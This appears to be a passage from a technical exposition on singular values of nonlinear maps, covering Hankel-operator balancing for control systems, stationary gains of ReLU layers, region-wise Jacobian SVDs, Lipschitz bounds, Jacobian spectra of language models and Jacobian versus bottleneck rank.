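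### Where the gain is stationary

A matrix A has the same gain ‖Av‖/‖v‖ at v and at 2v, so its gain depends only on the input's direction. The gain ‖f(u)‖/‖u‖ of a nonlinear map f can also depend on the input's length. Fujimoto and Scherpen's *Singular Value Analysis of Hankel Operators for General Nonlinear Systems* therefore fixes a length c and looks for the inputs of that length where the gain is stationary.

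With ‖u‖ fixed, this happens where ‖f(u)‖² is stationary. Let df(u) be the derivative of f at u, which for finite lists of numbers is the Jacobian matrix. A small step h changes f(u) by df(u)h, so to first order it changes the squared length of the output by

2⟨f(u), df(u)h⟩ = 2⟨(df(u))*f(u), h⟩,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. The nonlinear map f has no ordinary adjoint, but df(u) is linear and does have one, (df(u))*. Steps that keep the length of u fixed are orthogonal to u. If the change is zero for all of them, then (df(u))*f(u) has no component orthogonal to u and must be a multiple of u. The condition for a singular vector v is therefore

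(df(v))* f(v) = λv.

The singular value of f at a singular vector v is the gain σ = ‖f(v)‖/‖v‖. If f is a matrix A, its derivative is A everywhere, and the condition that defines v becomes AᵀAv = λv, with λ = σ².

For nonlinear maps, λ and σ² generally differ. Fujimoto and Scherpen point out in *Singular Value Analysis and Balanced Realizations for Nonlinear Systems* that λ can even be negative. For f(u) = sin u with scalar u, the gain at u = 2 is 0.455, but λ = (sin 2 · cos 2)/2 = −0.189. λ is negative because the output shrinks as the input grows past 2. If ρ(s) is the singular value at input length s, then λ = ρ² + (s/2)·dρ²/ds, so λ equals ρ² only where the gain doesn't change with length.

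### Past inputs and future outputs

A control system has an input u(t), an output y(t) and a state x(t), a list of n numbers that contains everything about the past that affects the future. One example with a single state is

ẋ = −x − x³ + u, y = x,

where ẋ is the rate of change of x. With no input, the state decays to zero.

The Hankel operator H maps the input before time 0 to the output after time 0, with the input switched off at time 0. These inputs and outputs are functions of time, and the energy of such a function is its squared length, the integral of its squared values. *Nonlinear input-normal realizations based on the differential eigenstructure of hankel operators* (2005) shows that the derivative of H and the adjoint of that derivative are also dynamical systems. Solving the stationarity equation directly would mean searching over functions of time.

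The state makes the search much smaller, because a past input can affect the future only through x(0). Fujimoto and Scherpen use two functions of the state:

- The controllability function L_c(x) is half the least input energy that brings the system from rest to the state x.
- The observability function L_o(x) is half the energy of the output when the system starts at x and receives no further input.

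The gain of H at the cheapest input leading to x is √(L_o(x)/L_c(x)).

For the one-state example, L_c(x) = x² + x⁴/2 and L_o(x) = ¼ln(1 + x²). The gain is close to 0.5 for small states and falls to 0.34 at x = 1, because the cubic term makes larger states harder to reach and makes them decay faster. The smallest input leading to x = 1 has length √3. The system's single Hankel singular value is therefore a function ρ(s) of the input length s, with ρ(0) = 0.5 and ρ(√3) = 0.34.

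With several states, the cheapest inputs of length s lead to the states where L_c(x) = s²/2. For L_o to be stationary on this surface, its gradient must be parallel to that of L_c:

∇L_o(ξ) = λ∇L_c(ξ).

Fujimoto and Scherpen prove that the lowest-energy input leading to any solution ξ is a singular vector of H, so one can solve n equations for n numbers instead of searching over functions. In a linear system, L_c(x) = ½xᵀP⁻¹x and L_o(x) = ½xᵀQx, where the symmetric matrices P and Q are called Gramians. The equation becomes PQξ = λξ, and its solutions form lines through the origin.

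In a nonlinear system the lines become curves. Corbin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable computation of input-normal/output-diagonal balanced realization for control-affine polynomial systems*, use a two-state example for which both energy functions have explicit formulas, with L_c(x) = ½r² and r = ‖x‖. Solving the gradient equation at each r gives singular vectors in the directions (3, r²) and (−r², 3), with singular values

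ρ_1(r) = 2√((9 + r⁴)/(1 + r⁴)) and ρ_2(r) = √((9 + r⁴)/(1 + r⁴)).

Near the origin, the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the gains are 6 and 3, as for a linear system. At r = 1, both directions have turned by 18° and the gains have fallen to 4.47 and 2.24.

Fujimoto and Scherpen prove that n such curves exist in some neighbourhood of the origin under three conditions. First, the maps from past input to state, from state to least-energy input, and from state to future output must be differentiable. Second, the matrices of second derivatives of L_c and L_o at the origin must be positive definite. Third, the linearised system, which keeps only the first-order terms of the equations at the origin, must have n distinct Hankel singular values.

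### Dropping the weakest states

Engineers use Hankel singular values to decide which states to leave out. In a linear system they can choose coordinates in which P and Q are both the diagonal matrix of singular values σ_1, …, σ_n. A coordinate with a small σ_i takes a lot of input energy to excite and produces little output energy. Balanced truncation sets coordinates k+1 to n to zero and deletes their equations. The smaller system keeps the singular values σ_1, …, σ_k, so it has the same Hankel norm σ_1, which is the largest gain of H. For every input, its output differs from the original output by at most 2(σ_(k+1) + … + σ_n) times the norm of the input. Unlike the truncated SVD, balanced truncation does not give the best possible approximation.

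The nonlinear version uses a curved change of coordinates that turns the n solution curves into axes. This change must also make the derivatives of L_c and L_o with respect to each coordinate vanish exactly where that coordinate is zero. The curves are then ranked by their singular values, and we can cut after the k-th curve if ρ_k is larger than ρ_(k+1) on both sides of the origin.

The condition on derivatives ensures that truncation keeps the energy functions. If the system without input follows ẋ = F(x) and has output h(x), then

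∇L_o(x)·F(x) + ½‖h(x)‖² = 0,

because the output energy still to come decreases at the rate at which the system produces output. On the states we keep, the derivatives of L_o in the dropped directions are zero, so those terms disappear. What remains is the same equation for the smaller system. A similar argument works for L_c. The smaller system therefore has the original energy functions on the kept states and the original ρ_1, …, ρ_k. Truncation also preserves controllability, observability and local stability.

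In their overview, Fujimoto and Scherpen report that nobody had found a nonlinear counterpart of the linear error bound. We know the singular values of the smaller model, but we can't use them to bound how far its output can be from the original model's. For discrete-time systems, the 2003 theory gives the singular values, but the proof that truncation preserves them doesn't carry over.

### Several singular value functions for one system

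Scherpen's original theory of 1993 used singular value functions that could depend on the whole state. It chose coordinates with L_c(x) = ½‖x‖² and wrote L_o(x) = ½(τ_1(x)x_1² + … + τ_n(x)x_n²). Fujimoto and Scherpen show with a two-state example that this doesn't determine the τ_i. Suppose

L_o(x) = ½(2x_1² + x_2² + x_1²x_2²).

The term x_1²x_2² can be assigned to either coordinate or split between them, so τ_1 = 2 + kx_2² and τ_2 = 1 + (1 − k)x_1² are valid for every number k. Different choices of k can lead to different reduced models.

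The later theory evaluates each function only on its own axis, where the shared term is zero. For any k, τ_1(x_1, 0) = 2 and τ_2(0, x_2) = 1, so the singular values are √2 and 1. Each of these axis singular value functions depends on one number, and the stationarity equation determines the axes.

However, further solutions can exist away from the origin. In this example, the gradient equation also holds wherever x_1² = 1 + x_2², and such points exist at every r above 1. At r = 2, one of them is (1.58, 1.22), where the gain is 1.60, larger than the √2 on the first axis. The two axes therefore give every stationary gain only for states close enough to the origin.

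This also limits the claim that truncation preserves the Hankel norm. Fujimoto and Scherpen state it for the case where ρ_1 exists at every input length. The system with ẋ = −x/2 + u and outputs √2x_1, x_2 and √2x_1x_2 has the same energy functions as the example, and its ρ_1 is √2 at every length. Dropping x_2 leaves a system with Hankel norm √2, but the full system's gain at the extra solutions grows without limit as r increases. Truncation preserves the norm only if ρ_1 is also the largest gain at every length, which the existence of the curves doesn't guarantee.

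With three or more states, the coordinates aren't unique either. Corbin and colleagues count equations and unknowns at each polynomial degree. The numbers match with two states, but with three, the quadratic part of the transformation has 18 coefficients and only 17 equations. The missing equation concerns the products z_2z_3, z_1z_3 and z_1z_2 of the new coordinates. These products vanish on the axes, so the axis singular values don't change. But the surface z_3 = 0, which contains the states that a two-state model keeps, can curve in different ways.

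### Computing the curves with Taylor series

Finding L_c and L_o means solving partial differential equations, which can rarely be done exactly. One approach is to approximate each function with a Taylor polynomial around the origin and solve for its coefficients one degree at a time. Before 2024, the largest published example of nonlinear balancing had six states. In *Nonlinear Balanced Truncation Model Reduction Through Scalable Taylor Series*, Corbin and Kramer (2026) carry out the whole procedure, including the reduced model, for up to 768 states with a quadratic change of coordinates (about 54 minutes on a laptop) and 96 with a cubic one (about three minutes). They tested it on a bending beam, divided into more and more pieces, and reduced the model to six states each time.

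The polynomials are accurate only near the origin. For the two-state example with gains 6 and 3, Corbin and colleagues obtain ρ_1² ≈ 36 − 32r⁴. This gives a gain of 5.83 at r = 0.5, where the exact value is 5.84, but a gain of 2 at r = 1, where the exact value is 4.47. Far from the origin, two sets of new coordinates can also describe the same state. Corbin and Kramer found that using the polynomial change of coordinates too far from the origin can cause large errors or instability, and there is no known way to tell in advance how far is safe.

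It is also unclear how much curved coordinates help. For a double pendulum with a motor at its upper joint, Fujimoto and Scherpen calculated singular values of 0.445, 0.415, 0.008 and 0.003 at the origin, so they kept two of the four states. Their nonlinear reduced model reproduced the height of the pendulum's tip, which a linearised model missed because the linear part of 1 − cos x is zero. Corbin and Kramer added a third model, which keeps the nonlinear equations but uses the straight coordinates of linear balancing. Their output errors were:

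| Two-state model | Horizontal position | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Linearised equations | 0.533 | 1.61 |
| Nonlinear equations, straight coordinates | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| Nonlinear equations, curved coordinates | 0.267 | 0.026 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from keeping the nonlinear equations.

Curved coordinates helped more in a three-state example, reducing the error from 2.59 to 0.54. Corbin and Kramer built this example by bending the coordinates of a linear system, so a curved transformation could undo the nonlinearity exactly. In the beam, a more natural case, the tip also moves slightly lengthwise when the beam bends sideways. A reduced model with straight coordinates lost this lengthwise movement completely, but models with quadratic or cubic coordinates kept it.

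Corbin and Kramer conclude that the main obstacle is the requirement that singular values be distinct and nonzero, rather than computing time. Corbin and colleagues had tested the change of coordinates on a chain of masses and springs. It failed with six states because two singular values both equaled 0.3536, and it worked for the sizes they report from 8 to 50. It failed again with 64 states because many singular values were too close to zero to tell apart. Equal singular values of a matrix only leave a choice of singular vectors, but in the nonlinear case they can make the equations for the higher-degree terms unsolvable. Small singular values are also the reason a system can be reduced. To avoid them in the beam, Corbin and Kramer had to give every state its own input and output.

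### The stationary gains of the two-neuron layer

For the two-neuron layer f, where A has rows (0, 1) and (1, −1) and D_x marks the active neurons, the stationarity equation in each sector becomes

AᵀD_xAv = λv,

so v must be an eigenvector of the sector's matrix (and thus a right singular vector of its Jacobian) and must also lie in that sector.

| Active neurons | Rows of AᵀD_xA | Solution in the sector | λ | Gain |
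|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | (1, −1), (−1, 2) | (0.851, 0.526) | 0.382 | 0.618 |
| first | (0, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| second | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | (1, −1)/√2 | 2 | √2 |
| none | (0, 0), (0, 0) | every direction | 0 | 0 |

The other eigenvectors lie outside their sectors, or on an edge where the gain is zero. This leaves the stationary gains we found earlier. The directions of the three nonzero gains are 58°, 77° and 135° apart, so no two are orthogonal. Here λ = σ², as for a matrix, because multiplying the input by a positive number doesn't change the gain.

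The equation also applies at the edges between sectors, because ‖f(x)‖² is differentiable there. It is a sum of squares of the form max(0, t)², which have continuous derivatives even though max(0, t) has a corner at t = 0. Since D_x f(x) = f(x), the equation reduces to Aᵀf(v) = λv, which gives the stationary gains of any ReLU layer.

The gain of a nonlinear network can have many more stationary directions than the input has dimensions. Take two inputs and three ReLU neurons whose weight vectors have length one and point at 0°, 120° and 240°. At each of these angles only one neuron is active, and the gain is 1. Halfway between them two neurons are active, and the gain is 0.707. The gain is stationary in all six directions.

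Fujimoto and Scherpen's theorem about n curves doesn't apply to these layers because its proof starts from the linearised system at the origin. All four sectors of the two-neuron layer meet at the origin, each with a different matrix, so the layer has no derivative or Taylor series there. The layer also looks the same at every scale, so it doesn't get closer to linear near the origin.

Smoothing the ReLU restores the derivative, but the theorem's result near the origin then has little to do with the original layer. One smooth replacement for max(0, t) is ½(t + √(t² + ε²) − ε) for a small ε > 0, which is zero at t = 0 and differs from the ReLU by at most ε/2. Its slope at 0 is ½, so for inputs much shorter than ε the smoothed layer acts like ½A. The theorem then gives two curves, which start along v_1 and v_2 with gains of 0.809 and 0.309.

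For inputs much longer than ε, the layer is close to f again. One half of the v_1 curve turns towards (1, −1), where the gain approaches √2, and the opposite half turns towards (0, 1), where it approaches 1. The v_2 curve has a gain approaching 0.618 on one side and 0 on the other. The third nonzero value appears because the two halves of a curve, which would have equal gains for a matrix, have different gains here. Two curves have only four halves, but the three-neuron layer has six stationary directions. If we change its weights slightly to make the singular values of its matrix distinct, all six remain, and at least two must belong to solutions that start away from the origin. The theorem does not cover such solutions, and the neighbourhood it does cover shrinks to a point as ε goes to zero.

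## The SVD of a network's Jacobian, region by region

Away from the edges of its sectors, the two-neuron layer has a derivative without any smoothing, and within a sector this derivative gives the layer's output exactly, not just to first order. Deep ReLU networks work the same way. Take a network without biases that multiplies its input by W_1, applies a ReLU, multiplies by W_2, and so on up to a last matrix W_L. For an input x, let D_ℓ(x) be the diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that marks the active neurons in layer ℓ, like D_x for a single layer. Then f(x) = J(x)x, where

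J(x) = W_L D_(L−1)(x) W_(L−1) … D_1(x) W_1.

All inputs that activate the same neurons form a linear region and share the same matrix J(x), the Jacobian of f. If the network has biases, f(x) = J(x)x + c(x), where c(x) is also constant within a region. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (Haas, Gatine and colleagues, 2026) describes a bias-free network as a collection of matrices built from the same weights and a rule that assigns one of these matrices to each input.

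### What a local SVD is optimal for

Each J(x) has an ordinary SVD. If x moves by a small step h and stays in its region, the output changes by exactly J(x)h. Since h can point in any direction, the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem implies that the truncation J_k(x) has the smallest worst-case error in predicting these changes among matrices of rank at most k.

The truncated SVD of J(x) need not be the best choice for predicting the outputs, because the inputs in a region don't point in every direction. In the two-neuron layer, both neurons are active between 0° and 45°, and J(x) is the full matrix A. The truncation A_1 has a worst-case error of 0.618 there, at v_2. Projecting the outputs of A onto the line through (0.577, 0.816) gives another rank-one matrix, whose error on unit inputs in this sector is at most 0.577. Its error in approximating A reaches 1.51 outside the sector, but the layer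 doesn't use A there.

### Truncating at every point

We could still try to approximate the whole network by truncating each local matrix J(x) to rank k, which gives the map x ↦ J_k(x)x. The error of this map at x is at most σ_(k+1)(J(x))·‖x‖. For the two-neuron layer and k = 1, the map is exact wherever at most one neuron is active, because J(x) has rank one or zero there. In the remaining sector, where both neurons are active, the map equals A_1x.

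The truncated map isn't continuous. As the input approaches (1, 0), which lies on the edge between two sectors, from above, where both neurons are active, the map tends to A_1(1, 0) = (−0.447, 0.724). From below, it tends to (0, 1), which is the value of f at that point. The first limit has a negative entry, which no ReLU can output. Applying a ReLU after truncating changes that limit to (0, 0.724), which still leaves a jump of 0.276. On the other edge, the truncated map jumps by 0.602 at the unit input (1, 1)/√2.

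f itself doesn't jump when a single neuron switches on at a boundary. The Jacobian changes from J to J + pqᵀ, where qᵀx is the neuron's value before the ReLU and p is the neuron's effect on the output. On the boundary qᵀx = 0, so both matrices give the same output. At (1, 0), for example, q = (0, 1) and p = (1, 0). Truncation mixes pqᵀ with the rest of the matrix, so the two truncated matrices no longer agree everywhere on the boundary. The jump at x can be as large as ‖x‖ times the sum of the two discarded singular values σ_(k+1), one from each side.

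With a smooth activation function, J(x) changes continuously, but J_k(x) can still jump where σ_k and σ_(k+1) cross. For example, the matrix diag(1 + t, 1 − t) changes smoothly with t, but its rank-one truncation switches from keeping the second coordinate to keeping the first at t = 0.

The truncated pieces also don't share a small set of directions. In the two-neuron layer, the leading right singular vector is v_1, (0, 1) or (1, −1)/√2, depending on the sector. The rank-one outputs lie on three different lines, so we need to know the sector as well as one number to recover an output. The approximating layers max(0, L_kx) used to define the ReLU singular values avoid both problems, because they use the same matrix L_k for every input.

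### How many regions there are

A table of local SVDs needs an entry for every region, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, a 2023 survey, gives an example with a single input between 0 and 1. Each layer has four neurons, which combine into a zigzag that crosses the whole interval four times. The second layer applies its zigzag to each of the first layer's crossings, which makes 16 regions, and L layers make 4^L. Ten layers, with 40 neurons in total, make more than a million.

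For n_0 inputs and L hidden layers with n_1, …, n_L neurons, each layer at least as wide as the input, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that some choice of weights and biases gives at least

⌊n_1/n_0⌋^(n_0) · … · ⌊n_(L−1)/n_0⌋^(n_0) · [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, n_0)]

regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. With two inputs and five layers of ten neurons, this is 25⁴ × 56, or about 22 million. A single layer with the same 50 neurons has at most 1,276.

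Weights that produce close to the exponential maximum number of regions are unusual. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in a randomly initialised network, the average number of regions along a straight line grows only in proportion to the total number of neurons, and experiments suggest that training doesn't bring it near the maximum. But it also finds that the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary shrinks like one over the number of neurons, so in a large network each local SVD is exact only in a small neighbourhood.

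Just outside that neighbourhood, the old matrix J is still fairly accurate. After a neuron switches, using J gives an error of ‖p‖·|qᵀx|, which is zero on the boundary and grows with distance from it. In the two-neuron layer, using A at (1, −0.1) gives (−0.1, 1.1) instead of (0, 1.1). The error becomes hard to control only after many neurons have switched.

### The largest singular value over all regions

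The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number K such that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ for all x and y. It limits how much a small change in the input can alter the output, so it is useful for checking whether a classifier resists deliberately chosen perturbations. For a ReLU network, it equals the largest σ_1(J(x)) over all regions.

For a matrix, the Lipschitz constant and the largest gain both equal σ_1. For the two-neuron layer, the largest gain is 1.414, but the Lipschitz constant is 1.618. They differ because v_1 lies outside the sector where both neurons are active, but two inputs inside that sector can differ by a multiple of v_1.

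The usual upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of the largest singular values of its weight matrices. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) explains when this bound is too high. The network attains it only if the gates between each pair of layers map the leading left singular vector of one matrix onto the leading right singular vector of the next. Gates can only shrink or delete entries, so they can't rotate one vector onto another. If the two vectors, u and v, are random unit vectors, the best gates keep the entries where u_iv_i is positive and delete the rest, and in high dimension the sum of the remaining products approaches 1/π. When each matrix has one dominant singular value, the true constant can therefore be smaller than the bound by a factor of about π for every ReLU layer, or about 97 for a network with five weight matrices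 and four ReLU layers.

Their improved method, SeqLip, searches separately between each pair of neighbouring matrices for the gate pattern that gives the largest norm. It still includes patterns that no input produces. For example, the network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) returns x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its two weight matrices each have norm √2, so the product bound is 2. SeqLip also gives 2, because it includes the pattern with both gates open, which no input produces.

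Finding out which patterns occur is the hard part. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Later results rule out several ways around this:

- Restricting the number of inputs d helps only while d is small. With n hidden neurons in one layer, listing the regions takes a number of steps that grows roughly like n^d. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that no algorithm can make the exponent grow more slowly than d, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long logic problems take to solve.
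- Approximation is hard too. If we measure lengths by the sum of absolute entries or by the largest one, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly d for general ReLU networks, as *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves under the same hypothesis.
- With two hidden layers, even a guarantee within some fixed factor, however large, is NP-hard. It is already NP-hard to decide whether a network g with one hidden layer ever gives a positive output. The network max(0, g(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of zero exactly when g never does, and an approximation within any factor has to tell zero from a positive number.

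These results concern the worst possible weights. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) replaces the ReLU with quadratic inequalities that the ReLU satisfies, which turns the search for an upper bound into a convex problem called a semidefinite program. On networks trained to recognise MNIST digits, the bounds nearly equalled the true Lipschitz constants.

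### Jacobian spectra of deep networks

The singular values of J(x) after the largest show how many directions of change the network responds to strongly. Multiplying many matrices tends to spread the product's singular values apart. Haas and colleagues prove this for products with random Gaussian weights and gates that open at random, provided enough gates stay open in each layer. As the number of layers L grows, (1/L)·ln σ_i approaches a number γ_i, and γ_1 > γ_2 > …, so σ_2/σ_1 shrinks exponentially.

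The ratio σ_2/σ_1 shrinks slowly, however. For layers of 128 neurons with half the gates open, their formula gives γ_1 − γ_2 ≈ 0.008, so in the long run each further layer lowers the ratio by less than 1%. When they trained a ten-layer network of this width on MNIST, its singular values split into two groups, which suggests that training affects the singular values more than depth does at this size. The gates were fixed, so the network was linear. In a ReLU network, the gates would depend on the input and change during training.

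Large language models mostly use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, along with attention and normalisation. They have no linear regions, and their Jacobians can change with every input. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact Jacobians for three such models on 1,000 Wikipedia text samples. They multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers to find how a small change at the start affects the final layer, and measured the effective rank of the product. The effective rank is exp(−Σp_i ln p_i), where p_i = σ_i²/Σ_j σ_j² and the σ_i are the product's singular values. It equals k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero.

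In Llama 3.1 8B, where the vectors passed between layers have 4,096 entries, the last layer's Jacobian had an effective rank of about 436, but the product of all 32 layers' Jacobians had an effective rank of only 6.7. For Gemma 4 E4B, the effective rank of the full product was 5.9. In OLMo 3 7B, for which earlier training checkpoints are public, the effective rank fell from about 326 with random weights to about 42 after training. Most of the concentration is therefore learned, although its extent varies widely between models.

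Fernando and Guitchounts traced the concentration to a part of each layer's Jacobian that its eigenvalues don't capture. They wrote the Jacobian as Q(Λ + N)Q*, with Q unitary (the complex counterpart of orthogonal), Λ a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and N zero on and below the diagonal. When N = 0, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues. Removing N from every layer of Llama raised the effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4. The concentration doesn't come from each layer passing its strongest outputs to the strongest inputs of the next, because the leading singular directions of neighbouring layers overlapped about as little as random directions would.

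These numbers aren't directly comparable with other reported values of "effective rank", because researchers use the term for different quantities. The table gives four of these quantities for the 2×2 matrix A, whose singular values are 1.618 and 0.618.

| Measure | Formula | Value for A |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | Σσ_i² / σ_1² | 1.15 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | exp(−Σp_i ln p_i) | 1.46 |
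| Participation ratio | (Σσ_i)² / Σσ_i² | 1.67 |
| Threshold count | number of σ_i above 0.01σ_1 | 2 |

*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) uses a participation ratio to study image encoders. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the singular values above a 1% threshold in the Jacobian from one layer's activations to the scores of the possible next tokens, and finds 57 for a Llama model and 139 for a Qwen model. These counts should be larger than what Fernando and Guitchounts found, since the threshold includes many directions that contribute almost nothing to a sum of squares. None of the first three measures shows that the remaining directions can be deleted safely, because their effect on an output also depends on how much of the input lies along them.

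### A matrix that is exact at one input

For a bias-free ReLU network, J(x) both reproduces the output at x and predicts how the output responds to small changes in x. In a language model, these two uses require different matrices. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, constructed matrices that reproduce the output. Many operations in these models have the form A(x)x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input. Golden ran the model on a text, fixed every A(x) at the value it took, and differentiated the model with those matrices held constant. The result, called the detached Jacobian, has one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding the results reproduced the output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³.

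A single smooth neuron shows how this matrix differs from the ordinary Jacobian. The Swish function is t·s(t), where s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). At t = 2, the frozen factor is s(2) = 0.881, and multiplying it by 2 gives the function's value, 1.762. The true slope at 2 is 1.091, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.182 instead. When t increases from 2 to 2.1, the slope gives a change of 0.109, which is correct to three decimals, while the frozen factor gives 0.088. For a ReLU, the factor is 0 or 1 and doesn't change with a small step, so it equals the true slope.

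Golden therefore calls the map "pointwise" linear, not piecewise linear. The detached Jacobian can be very different even a short distance from the original input. Golden argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and never fall between the token vectors. Each new text still requires a new set of matrices.

Reproducing the network's output exactly at a single input is also a weak requirement for a matrix. For any nonzero input x with output y, the rank-one matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y but contains no information about the network beyond y. The detached Jacobian is more informative because it follows the model's own operations, but its singular values still depend on what is frozen.

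Across 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. In a matrix with a stable rank of 1.01, the square of the largest singular value makes up 99% of the sum of the squared singular values. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden translated the leading singular vectors of Llama's matrices into nearby words. The output words included "most", which the model actually predicted, and the input words included "bridge" and "Marin".

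Golden also applied a matrix computed for one text to a different text. Adding its output to a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B made the model continue "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrix can therefore carry a concept to a new input, but this doesn't show that it approximates the model there. A matrix dominated by one singular value sends almost every input to a multiple of the same vector, so adding its output may have nearly the same effect as adding a fixed vector.

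### Averaging the Jacobians

Averaging the Jacobians over many inputs gives a single matrix with a single SVD. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), averages the Jacobians for each layer of a language model over 1,000 texts and all later positions in each text. It is meant to find which words an internal state tends to make the model say. The researchers average because the Jacobian for one text also reflects how the model happens to be using a concept in that text.

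The average of several Jacobians can have a very different spectrum from the individual matrices. For example, diag(1, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 1) each have one dominant direction, but their average, 0.55 times the identity, has none. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, looked for this effect in four language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they computed 768 exact Jacobians from the middle layer to the last, using texts including news, poems and computer code. In all four models, the singular values and singular vectors of the average differed clearly from those of the individual Jacobians.

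Ostrow and colleagues also show which directions the averaged SVD selects. The gain of the average along a direction v is the average length of the individual responses to v, multiplied by two factors between 0 and 1 that measure how consistent the response is across later positions in a text and across texts. A direction with a strong effect in every text can therefore vanish from the average if the effect changes sign from one text to another.

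In the two-neuron layer, each neuron is active for half of all directions, so the Jacobian averaged over the unit circle is ½A. Its singular values, 0.809 and 0.309, don't occur in any of the four sectors. Since max(0, z) = ½z + ½|z|, the layer's output is ½Ax + ½|Ax|, and the averaged Jacobian omits the nonlinear term, ½|Ax|.

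## Counting dimensions: Jacobian rank and bottleneck rank

The singular values of a ReLU network's Jacobian can change from one linear region to the next. We can ask a coarser question, which is how many dimensions the network uses, regardless of how strongly it stretches them. For a matrix the answer is the rank, the number of nonzero singular values. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, lists four properties that a rank for piecewise linear maps should have:

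1. It is a whole number.
2. The rank of a composition f∘g is at most the rank of f and at most the rank of g.
3. The rank of f + g is at most the sum of the two ranks.
4. The rank of an affine map x ↦ Ax + b is the rank of A.

At least two definitions satisfy all four properties. The Jacobian rank is the largest rank that J(x) takes in any linear region. The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which f = h∘g, where g and h are piecewise linear and g outputs k numbers. The two ranks agree for every map that becomes linear after an invertible piecewise linear change of coordinates on each side, because, by property 2, such a change does not alter either rank.

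The Jacobian rank never exceeds the bottleneck rank. If f = h∘g passes through k dimensions, then by the chain rule J(x) is the product of a matrix with k columns and a matrix with k rows, so its rank is at most k.

For a single ReLU layer max(0, Ax + b), both ranks equal the rank k of A. The layer depends on x only through k numbers, so its bottleneck rank is at most k. The neurons for k linearly independent rows of A can take any k values before the ReLU, so some input makes them all active. The Jacobian at that input contains all k rows and so has rank k. The two-neuron layer therefore has rank 2 under both definitions, even though its Jacobian has rank 2 in only one eighth of all directions.

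### A closed loop does not fit into a line

The two ranks can differ once a network has more than one layer. Let Ω be the square ring of points in the plane whose larger coordinate, in absolute value, lies between 1 and 2. Let f clip each coordinate to the interval from −1 to 1. ReLUs can do this, since max(0, t + 1) − max(0, t − 1) − 1 clips a number t. Every point of Ω has at least one coordinate at or beyond ±1, so f sends the ring onto the outline of the square with corners (±1, ±1) and leaves each point of the outline fixed.

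The Jacobian of f is diag(0, 1) or diag(1, 0) where f clips one coordinate, and zero where it clips both, so f has Jacobian rank 1. Its bottleneck rank is 2. If it were 1, we could write f = h∘g, with g(x) a single number. Since f fixes every point of the outline, g would have to give each of these points a different number. But as we go once around the outline from the point where g is smallest, g rises to its largest value and then comes back down, taking every value in between a second time.

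The Jacobian rank and bottleneck rank can differ even when Ω has no hole. Jacot's example maps the whole plane onto its two diagonals, and four arms meeting at a point don't fit into a line either. The gap is limited, at least on a bounded domain made of finitely many polytopes. There, a map of Jacobian rank k has an image made of flat pieces of at most k dimensions. By a classical theorem of topology, any such set fits into 2k + 1 dimensions without overlapping itself, so the bottleneck rank is at most 2k + 1.

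### The cost of a function in a very deep network

Jacot introduced the two ranks to describe which functions deep networks tend to learn. Weight decay, a common training method, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The quantity R_L(f) is the smallest such sum, biases included, over all networks with L layers that compute f on a bounded domain. Among functions that fit the data equally well, weight decay favours those with a low R_L(f).

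A network without ReLUs or biases multiplies its weight matrices together. If the product is A, with rank k, the cost is

R_L(A) = L(σ_1^(2/L) + … + σ_k^(2/L)).

In the network that attains the minimum R_L(A), each layer scales the i-th direction by σ_i^(1/L). The sum in brackets is a power of a Schatten norm, which applies the usual p-norm formula to the singular values, here with p = 2/L. As L grows, σ^(2/L) tends to 1 for every positive σ, so R_L(A)/L tends to the rank of A. For diag(1, 0.01), R_L/L is 1.01 with two layers, 1.40 with ten and 1.91 with a hundred. In a deep enough network, a direction with a gain of 0.01 adds almost as much to R_L as one with a gain of 1.

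Jacot proved a nonlinear counterpart. For every piecewise linear f on a bounded domain, R_L(f)/L tends to a limit, and

Jacobian rank of f ≤ lim R_L(f)/L ≤ bottleneck rank of f.

The upper bound comes from factoring f as h∘g, where g has k outputs. A fixed number of layers at the start can compute g, and a fixed number at the end can compute h. Since the domain is bounded, we can shift the outputs of g so that they are never negative. A ReLU then leaves them unchanged, so every layer in between can be the k×k identity, whose squared entries sum to k. The squared weights of the whole network then sum to kL plus a constant.

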